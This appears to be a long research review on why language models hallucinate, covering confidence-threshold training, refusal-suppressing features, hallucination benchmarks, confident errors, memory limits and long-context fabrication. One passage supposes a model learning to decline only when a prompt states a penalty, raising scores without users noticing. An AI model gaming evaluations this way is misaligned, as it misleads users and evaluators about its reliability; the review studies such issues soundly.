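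*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that six of eight attempts are wrong and two decline. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average reward is −0.75, so declining is 0.75 above average and a wrong answer is 0.25 below. With a penalty of 9, these differences and the standard deviation are both nine times as large. The division cancels the size of the penalty, so declining gets 1.73 and a wrong answer −0.58 in both cases. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards, so the model rarely received any signal that it should be more cautious when the threshold was higher.

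He and his colleagues removed the division. The large penalties could then have dominated training, since a threshold of 0.99 carries a penalty of 99. They therefore multiplied all the rewards for a threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ, and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice. At b = 1, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong answer scores −t.

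A model with 4 billion parameters, trained this way on mathematics and Wikipedia-based questions, did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight test sets, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, barely changed its behavior. The new training had almost no effect on what the models could answer. When a 30-billion-parameter version had to answer every question, its average accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 52.3% under the usual reward.

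This comes close to the experiment needed to follow up on the correlation between uncertainty and error, because it changes how a model responds to uncertainty while keeping the questions the same. It shows that the reward used in training affects how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show that public leaderboard scores have the same effect.

At a threshold of 0.9, the smaller model's 81% is still 9 points short of the target. On a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger model got 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. Even when it was free to decline, only about 9% of its answers were right, as implied by its average shortfall of 0.368 from the thresholds. It declined much more often than the model trained with the usual reward, but it was hardly any better at choosing which questions to decline. He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often come from missing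 knowledge, which limits how well a model can sort right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5-mini sorted similar questions far better, so not all models fail this way.

Another approach, RLCR, trains a model to state its confidence as a number, and a separate program withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. Neither approach is clearly better, since the 30-billion-parameter model balanced right and wrong answers better with the threshold in the prompt, while the smaller model did better with RLCR.

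### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

Research on the internal workings of models suggests how they end up answering when they should decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular person. One group of features promotes a refusal and is active by default when a user asks a question. Another group responds to familiar names and suppresses the first.

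When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiarity features switch off the refusal and it answers basketball. Michael Batkin is an invented name, so the refusal stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

A similar error can happen without any interference, because a model can recognise a name without being able to answer a question about it. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. The researchers think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. With the refusal suppressed, the model produced a plausible title from his field.

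Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models, for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the signal for unfamiliar names made the chat version refuse questions about familiar ones, while strengthening the signal for familiar names made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. They also found the signals in the model before chat training, so chat training probably linked refusals to signals that pretraining had already produced.

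This account predicts that made-up answers are most common for subjects whose name is familiar but whose details are missing, rather than for the most obscure subjects. It also fits the grading argument, since rewarding guesses could lower the familiarity needed to suppress a refusal, although neither group tested this. The evidence covers simple questions about named things, and Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

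### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a late-2026 test of difficult factual questions, gives one point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

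The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. The published figures are enough to calculate the more useful breakdown for two of the models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score, penalty 1 | Net score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 45 |
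| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 2 |

Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, while Fable 5.1's works out to roughly 70%. Fable 5.1 answers only 22% of all the questions wrongly because it knows more of the answers than Carbon, but it guesses at most of the ones it doesn't know. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

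Net scores have risen a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models could answer. OpenAI has also reported progress on its own tests, where GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% (The Next Web, 2026), though these rates aren't comparable with those above.

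Newer models don't always guess less, however. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%. Anthropic wrote the questions for internal use. That leaves 27% wrong, about twice the share on which the model said it was unsure.

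### Would different tests change the models?

The grading argument is weakest in linking public tests to training. Kalai and colleagues show that the tests reward guessing, but not that developers respond to that reward. Some evidence suggests that developers have more freedom than the argument implies. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 are ranked on the same leaderboards, yet one declines to answer far more often than the other. The rewards a company uses in training are a more direct cause, and they can favour guessing regardless of what the leaderboards measure.

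The tests have begun to change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the nine tests that give no credit for declining to answer, from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis's current test of legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. It would be hard to tell how much of the recent improvement came from such changes, because models also learned more facts over the same period.

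One drawback of stated penalties, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that people rarely mention a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to decline when the prompt includes a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, which would improve its scores without most users noticing a difference.

### What declining costs

Every method that makes a model decline more often also loses some right answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check reduced GPT-5's right answers by about 7 points and its wrong answers by about 30. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reductions were 10 and 19 points. The check is therefore worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one with GPT-5, or about half with Gemini 3 Pro. That condition seems easy to meet for most factual questions.

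The trade-off gets worse when a model's confidence is unreliable. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. Accuracy rose with confidence, but the average gap between the two was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would not filter them out. Some refusals also seemed unnecessary, because the model answered the same questions correctly in other attempts.

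AA-Omniscience doesn't penalize a refusal beyond withholding the point for a correct answer. A model that declined every question would be useless, but it would score zero, which is higher than any model with more wrong answers than right ones. No single penalty can fix this, because the harm from an error varies with the question. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less damage than inventing a weight limit for a lift.

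Partial answers and clarifying questions would often serve people better than answering in full or declining to answer, but most of the tests and rewards described above have no way to give credit for them. A model that is unsure of a birthday may still be able to say that it falls in autumn, and if a question is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user means.

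## Why are some hallucinations stated with high confidence?

A model can assign a high probability to a false answer even when it answers the same question correctly when prompted differently. Such errors are the strongest evidence that uncertainty alone doesn't explain hallucination. One proposed cause is limited memory, since a model that can't store every fact exactly minimises its training loss by scoring some falsehoods as highly as facts. The theory is sound and small experiments fit it, but limited memory doesn't explain every confident error. In this section, a hallucination is a false answer or, in the memory experiments, a false statement that a model accepts as true.

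### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to exclude errors that come from ignorance. They asked models with 7 to 27 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each prompt included three worked examples, and the model answered each question once with its most likely tokens and five times by random sampling. If all six answers matched the reference exactly, the researchers counted the question as known and repeated it with one worked example and a new introduction. One introduction imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students who only needed to pass a test.

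Because unusual prompts might produce unrepresentative errors, the follow-up *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) added more ordinary introductions. The three base models then wrongly answered about 4–5% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers they had known, and 7–11% of those from Natural Questions. Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

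A model can give six correct answers without being sure. The sampling used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.80 and "Arctic fox" 0.20, sampling at this temperature picks the polar bear 94% of the time, and all five samples are right 74% of the time. Some "known" answers may therefore have been only moderately likely from the start.

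The researchers checked their test by steering, which means changing a model's internal activity while it answers. They subtracted the average activity for wrong answers from the average for right ones and added the difference to the model's activity. This corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, but only 5–7% on questions the model had failed six times out of six. The gap supports the distinction between the two groups, though steering failed to correct most errors in either.

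Kim and colleagues used a much looser test, which counted a model as knowing an answer if it answered correctly under any one rewording of the question. Among the questions that passed, Gemma answered the median question correctly under only 17% of the rewordings and Llama under 13%, so a model can evidently know an answer to varying degrees.

Much stronger models also make mistakes about things they know. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate answers, and separately tested them on the two facts that settle each choice. The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

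| Model | Wrong when it knew both facts | Wrong when it knew one | Share of all errors made knowing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.6% | 27% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 6.0% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 37% | 53% |

Errors were far more likely when the model lacked a fact. But Gemini rarely lacked one, so most of its errors came on questions where it had both facts.

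### How certain is "certain"?

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they looked for the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

Wrong answers above the threshold count as high-certainty errors. Across models, question sets and measures, *HACK* put their share at between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions. These are the figures for Mistral 7B:

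| Measure | TriviaQA, base | Natural Questions, base | TriviaQA, instruction-tuned | Natural Questions, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

The base model made high-certainty errors on roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer correctly and 4% of those from Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability.

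The researchers chose the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This was cautious, because wrong answers are rare and the natural proportions would have given a lower threshold and more "certain" errors. But the threshold is only the point that best separates right from wrong answers for a given model, and it can be quite low, such as 0.5 for Mistral in one test. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the example errors from the three base models have first-token probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. A top probability of 0.31 implies an entropy of at least 1.17 nats, which hardly counts as certainty.

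The instruction-tuned models provide better evidence. Their examples have probabilities of 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99. About 20% of the tuned Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, while the same share of the base version's errors had a probability of about 0.5 or more. The larger Gemma 2 27B made its errors with at least as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version.

First-token probability can also understate or overstate a model's certainty about its answer. The answer "species richness" had a first-token probability of 0.31, but its semantic entropy was zero because the sampled answers all meant the same thing. The uncertainty was more about wording than meaning. A short first token can begin many different names, so a high probability for that token is weak evidence of which name will follow. High-certainty errors did tend to have shorter first tokens, but Simhi and colleagues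 could not explain why.

Some of these errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Two of the six published examples look correct. One question asks for the measure of the number of species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", but the standard term is "species richness". Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the "hallucinated" answer is Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. Models are usually more confident when they are right, so correct answers mislabelled as errors should be more common among the high-certainty ones. A manual check for *HACK* found only one essentially correct answer among forty supposed errors, but those forty were drawn from all the errors, not just the confident ones.

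Many confident errors recur under different prompts, so they are not random noise. On Natural Questions, 35% of the high-certainty errors that the base Mistral made under either the child or the student prompt occurred under both, compared with 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. However, its least certain errors overlapped by 29%, so high certainty made little difference to the overlap. The difference was larger for the tuned version, where the most certain errors overlapped by 31% and the least certain by 16%.

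Readers usually see only the wording of an answer, which is a poor guide to the model's certainty. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers and 89% of right ones contained no hedge such as "probably". Using hedges to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.56. When a question left out necessary context, only 6% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A confidently worded error therefore doesn't challenge the uncertainty explanation unless the model's probabilities also show confidence.

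### Storing facts in too little memory

Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns facts missing from the training text. Guo and Li instead consider a model trained on every fact, which only has to distinguish them from a vast number of plausible falsehoods. The facts are arbitrary, like telephone numbers, so the model has to memorise them.

In 1970, Burton Bloom described a compact method for this task, now called a Bloom filter. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program uses fixed formulas called hash functions to turn the item into several positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item, it looks up that item's positions and accepts the item if every bit there is 1. The filter never rejects a stored item, but it accepts some items that were never stored, because stored items have already set all their bits to 1.

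Any filter that accepts every stored item and a fraction ε of all others needs at least about log₂(1/ε) bits per stored item when the stored items are a tiny share of the possible ones. A filter that accepts each statement at random with probability ε will accept all n particular facts with probability εⁿ, so a program would have to search through about 1/εⁿ random filters to find one that does. Recording which filter it found takes log₂(1/εⁿ), or n log₂(1/ε), bits.

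| False statements accepted | Bits per fact | Memory for a million facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.4 megabytes |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.8 megabytes |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.2 megabytes |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 2.5 megabytes |

An ordinary Bloom filter needs about 44% more than this minimum. With a false-positive rate of 1%, if there are a million facts among a trillion plausible statements, the filter accepts about ten billion falsehoods, or 10,000 for every fact.

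Guo and Li extend the result to models that give each statement a score between 0 and 1. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores for facts, and μ_N the distribution for non-facts. When facts are a tiny share of plausible statements, the minimum memory for n facts is about

n · KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. In the Bloom filter, every fact scores 1 and a non-fact scores 1 with probability ε, so the divergence is log₂(1/ε), as before. Forgetting some facts saves memory. A filter that accepts 1% of falsehoods and also rejects 10% of the facts needs 5.5 bits per fact instead of 6.6. Accepting no falsehoods at all takes unlimited memory as the number of plausible statements grows, unless the model rejects everything.

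Guo and Li prove that it is inefficient for a model with limited memory to give doubtful statements middling scores under the usual training loss, which is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The best model gives the same score x* to every fact and to a fraction q* of the non-facts, and gives the remaining non-facts zero. If some non-facts had a score that no fact received, the score alone would identify them as false, and the model could lower that score to zero without using more memory.

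The memory available determines how many falsehoods share the facts' score:

bits per fact = log₂(1/q*)

With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of all falsehoods (q* = 1/4) get the same score as the facts. The score that minimises the loss is x* = λ/(λ + q*), where λ is the total weight of facts in training relative to falsehoods. If the weights are equal, this score is 0.8. No threshold can separate the facts from those falsehoods, because one above 0.8 rejects every fact and one below it accepts all of those falsehoods.

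According to the theorem, some falsehoods are indistinguishable from facts and share their score, but that score need not be high. If facts and falsehoods were weighted by how many of each there are, with one fact per million falsehoods, the best shared score at 2 bits per fact would be about 0.000004. High confidence follows only if training gives facts far more weight than their numbers alone would give them. Ordinary training text contains few labelled falsehoods, so it's unclear which weighting best describes a real language model.

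### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory on two-layer transformers with about 9,000 to 33,000 parameters. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which the models learned to tell apart from other random strings. As predicted, the models gave high scores to most facts and to some non-facts. Their score distributions used about 12% more memory than the minimum needed for the errors they made. The prediction was less accurate when facts had a low weight, because the scores of both facts and non-facts then spread out.

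Giving facts more weight made the models accept more falsehoods. In runs where facts made up 0.3% of the possible strings, the losses correspond to about 33% of non-facts getting the same score as facts when both were weighted equally, and about 40% when facts were weighted four times as heavily. Guo and Li therefore suggest putting more emphasis on rejecting falsehoods in training.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained 2-billion-parameter model, to recognise 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false numbers began with the same digits as real ones and had valid check digits, so the model could not reject them by their form. Again, some false numbers scored as highly as the real ones. In one run the model stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN. By the formula, even a model that used this memory perfectly would score about one false number in eleven as highly as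 the real ones. Another set of runs used random 13-digit numbers. Across all twelve runs, the models used 14–22% more memory than the minimum. General pretraining made learning faster but did not bring memory use closer to the minimum.

These experiments support the theory's account of how errors are distributed, but the models only judged whether a string belonged to a list and did not write answers. The ISBN test also counted every number outside the chosen 10,000 as false, even if it belonged to a real book.

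### Facts seen but poorly stored

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, apply similar mathematics to answering questions. They assume N questions, each with one of K answers assigned at random. A model sees the answers to M of them and keeps B bits of memory. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) · δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The first term covers facts the model saw but stored poorly, and δ*(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. The second term covers guesses on facts it never saw. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold about 48 facts. The table covers 5,000 questions and shows what happens when a model has to spread 160 bits over more facts.

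| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Minimum error, seen facts | Error, unseen facts | Minimum error overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 90% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 90% | 85.5% |

Overall error falls slightly as the model is given more facts, even though it recalls each one less reliably. A test that reports only total accuracy would not show this drop in reliability.

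Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern by teaching Qwen3-8B random facts that linked invented names to digits. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA's "rank" controls how many weights it adds. The table gives the error rate on facts the model was trained on.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
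| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The results follow the predicted direction, but the models probably had not reached their storage limit. Given Qwen3-8B's dimensions, rank 4 adds about 3 million parameters. Storing 8,192 digits takes about 27,000 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter, while Guo and Li's rank-4 models stored about 0.17. Even at rank 64, with about 50 million added parameters, the model failed on most of the 28,672 facts. The failures more likely came from too little training, since each fact appeared only 20 times, or from interference between facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rank is only a stand-in for memory and that the training method also affects how much a model can store.

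Another result from Wang and colleagues may help explain why a model errs on answers it knows. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned 2,048 facts made errors on 5% of direct questions, but on 20% of paraphrased ones and 24% of those that described the relation differently. A model may recall a weakly stored fact under one wording but not another, which resembles the prompt effects that Simhi and colleagues found. But Wang and colleagues counted wrong answers without measuring how confident the models were in them, and their theory predicts false recall whether or not the model is sure.

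### Uncertainty that the output does not show

One defense of the uncertainty explanation is that output probabilities miss part of a model's uncertainty. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low output entropy, but its epistemic uncertainty may still show up as disagreement with other models.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They defined a model's epistemic uncertainty as

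(average similarity among its own answers) − (average similarity between its answers and other models' answers)

If a model's own answers have an average similarity of 0.95, and their similarity to other models' answers is 0.40, the score is the difference, 0.55. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, wrong answers had significantly higher scores than right ones. The score worked best on questions with a single correct answer.

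Another method takes less compute. It gives one model's answer to a second model and measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the answer's tokens. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), this method detected errors on MMLU better than the first model's entropy did in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

Comparing answers across models should catch many of the errors that models make on questions whose answers they know. In *HACK*, when two models both knew the answers, their errors overlapped by only 9–16%. But comparison misses mistakes that the models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on graduate-level science questions, but one of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to rule out chance.

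Disagreement between models is useful for detecting errors, but it can't cause a model to hallucinate. Nothing inside a model depends on what other models would answer, so their disagreement can't make it fall back on common text or guess. Using this disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty therefore keeps the link between uncertainty and error, but gives up the claim that the model responds to its own uncertainty.

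Signals inside the model could play that role. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on internal activity were more informative than those based on output for errors that persisted under every rewording. Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal activity that caught more high-certainty errors than methods based on output certainty. A classifier trained on one type of prompt also worked almost as well on others. So a model's internal activity can differ between right and wrong answers even when its output probabilities are similar. That difference may not be uncertainty, because a classifier trained on labelled answers will use anything that goes with error, such as how familiar a name is. Without independent evidence, calling the difference uncertainty would make the explanation true by definition.

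### When the source contains the facts

Giving a model a source should remove the memory limit, because the model no longer has to keep the facts in its weights. Guo and Li make this argument for systems that retrieve documents. If limited memory were the main cause of hallucination, models should almost never hallucinate when the source contains the answer and they can find it there.

Sources help, but models still contradict them. When passages were altered, some models confidently repeated the original answer from training. Poor storage doesn't explain this error, because the models remembered the fact well enough to override the passage. Limited memory also doesn't explain why a summariser would add the year of an election when the article never mentions it, since the model doesn't need to store anything to leave the year out.

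Wang and colleagues suggest that facts in a prompt may compete for a model's limited attention, much as training facts compete for memory. They gave models lists of facts and asked about one near the middle, wording the question differently from the list. Models made more errors as the lists grew. Wang and colleagues present the comparison with memory only as an analogy, because they didn't measure how much information from a prompt a model can use at once.

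## Does hallucination increase as the source gets longer?

Models tend to invent more when they answer from longer documents, but the size of the increase depends on the model and the question. In the experiments below, a hallucination is an answer that the source doesn't support, and the fabrication rate is the share of questions about things absent from the source that a model answers with invented content. As the source grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose from 7% to 10% for one open model and from 7% to 70% for another. In a different test, with sources of up to 512,000 tokens, five models invented nothing but declined more and more questions that the source could settle. The evidence best fits the idea that models guess when they fail to notice that a fact is missing. Some evidence, only from small models, also suggests that models answer from memory instead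 of the source more often when the input is long.

### What each explanation predicts

The middle column below gives claims from the papers discussed earlier, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Explanation | What its authors say | Inferred for longer sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback on common text | Uncertain models default to words that are likely without the source | More fallback, if the relevant passage has less influence |
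| Order of the evidence | The spread of predictions grows with the logarithm of the number of passages | Less stable answers |
| Calibration | A system could check each claim against its source, so it has no statistical need to invent | No increase, unless checking gets harder |
| Limited memory | A source relieves the limit, though facts in a prompt may compete for attention | A source with the answer should help at any length |
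| Rewarded guessing | Guessing pays whenever a search fails to settle the question | More fabrication, if absence is harder to recognise |

A passage might lose influence because of how transformers spread their attention. At each step, the model scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose only one token matters, and its score is higher by Δ than those of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

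e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 10, the weight is 0.92 in a text of 2,000 tokens, 0.41 at 32,000 and 0.10 at 200,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the Δ needed to keep a fixed share of the weight on the relevant tokens grows with the logarithm of n. Keeping half the weight on one token requires a Δ of 10.4 at 32,000 tokens and 12.2 at 200,000, a modest increase that a model might learn to make.

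Longer sources don't necessarily make a model more uncertain, either. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) measured entropy on ordinary books and scientific documents as the preceding text grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes (roughly 25,000 tokens). Entropy fell steadily, by about 0.9 to 1.0 nats per token in total. The average negative log probability of the actual text was never more than 4% above the entropy, so the models did not become overconfident. If uncertainty were all that mattered, a longer source of this kind should reduce hallucination. This may not apply to a large collection of documents, because most of it has no bearing on a particular question, whereas the earlier chapters of a book help predict the next one.

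### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Early evidence suggested that models could hallucinate more when the source was short. For *FaithBench* (2024), Bao, Li and colleagues had people, most of them experts, mark unsupported content in ten models' summaries of 66 passages. Some models hallucinated more on the shorter passages, often by adding details missing from the passage. Models may be more likely to pad a summary when the text is very short. But the median passage had only 184 words, few had more than 400, and the researchers kept only passages whose summaries automatic detectors had often disagreed about. We therefore can't infer much from this result about sources a hundred times as long.

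*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of long sources, covering 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 172 billion tokens. Its method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts. A program uses templates to turn the facts into business documents, so the correct answers are known without human or AI judges. Some questions are about people or companies that appear in none of the documents. Others are about a detail that one document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.

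The table gives fabrication rates for some of the models. Each figure is the lowest rate across four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
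| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

All eleven models tested at 200K tokens fabricated more there than at 32K. The median increase was 9.6 percentage points, with a range from 0.7 points for Qwen3 4B to 62.5 for GLM 4.6. The lowest rate among all models tested rose from 1.19% at 32K to at least 10% at 200K, but this exaggerates the effect of length because the five models with the lowest rates at 32K don't support 200K tokens and were left out of the longer test.

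The evidence for a rise between 32K and 128K is weaker. Of the 26 models tested at both lengths, 19 fabricated more at 128K and seven fabricated less, and the median change was an increase of 3.8 percentage points. A change that small could come from the choice of questions. In an earlier RIKER test, Qwen3 235B's rate varied from 11.2% to 18.5% between four sets of questions about the same documents. At each length, all the models answered the same set of questions, so a harder set at 128K could have raised many of their rates together.

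More chances for error can't by themselves explain why length affects models so differently. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 both started with a hallucination rate of 7.04%. If every additional 32K tokens added another independent 7.04% chance of mistaking something for the missing item, their rates would have been about 25% at 128K and 37% at 200K. Qwen3 Next stayed far below those rates, while GLM 4.6 ended far above them. GLM 4.6 also got much worse at finding facts that were in the documents, with its best accuracy falling from 95% to 58%.

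### Why the two RIKER studies differ

In Roig's earlier study, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025), Qwen3 Next seemed to fabricate much less with longer sources. Its fabrication rate was 40.9% at 32K, 9.6% at 128K and 15.2% at 200K. In the 2026 study, the same model's rate at 32K was 7.0%.

The main reason is probably the small number of questions. The earlier 32K test had 110 questions, of which only about 10% concerned missing facts. The published rates fit 11 such questions asked eight times each, so consistently getting one more question wrong would add nine percentage points to a model's rate. Repeating the questions reduces random variation in a model's answers, but it can't make up for an unrepresentative set. Roig also blames the small set for the odd result.

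The 2025 study included a larger test, with four sets of 150 questions about missing facts. The paper's text says the documents are 128K tokens long, but one of its tables lists them as 32K. The 32K figure must be right, because the models read an average of about 27,500 tokens per question. The next table compares the three results at 32K.

| Model | 2025, small set | 2025, larger sets | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
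| GLM 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.6 | 10.2% | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 40.9% | 19.9% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 38.8% | 49.5% |

Using more questions accounts for 21 of the 34 points between Qwen3 Next's highest and lowest figures. The rest may come from new documents and questions, or from the temperature, which was fixed at 0.4 in 2025 but chosen to suit each model in 2026. Software can also affect the results. In the 2026 study, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on one group of servers and between 6.4% and 8.4% on another. Roig suspects the servers were using different versions of the program that runs the model.

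GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose to 78.6% at 200K in the first study and 69.5% in the second. The order of the documents is unlikely to explain increases of this size. The 2025 test used 110 documents at 32K and 637 at 200K. At the rate of growth that Chlon and colleagues measured for gpt-4.1-mini, adding that many documents would increase the average shift in an answer's probability from reordering by only about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate extends their formula well beyond the 60 passages they tested, and neither RIKER study reports shuffling the documents, so we don't know whether answers become less stable at these lengths.

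### No invented answers at 512,000 tokens

Eliav (2026) reports a very different result in *Prompt Design at Scale*. A program created 8,780 imaginary solar systems, guilds and creatures and presented the same facts in four formats. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash received up to 512K tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models (27 and 35 billion parameters) received up to 128K.

Up to 64K tokens, all five models recalled 98–100% of the facts they were asked about, whatever the format. At greater lengths, accuracy depended on the format, as these results show:

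| Model and length | Markdown lists | Plain lines | Prose | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128K | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256K | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512K | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256K | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512K | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

No format was best throughout. Plain lines gave Haiku its worst result and Sonnet its best at 512K. The lengths are nominal, since the longest plain version has only about 374,000 tokens and the longest table version about 512,000. But the number of tokens can't explain the differences, because Sonnet did better with the tables than with the shorter prose. Each figure comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences mean little.

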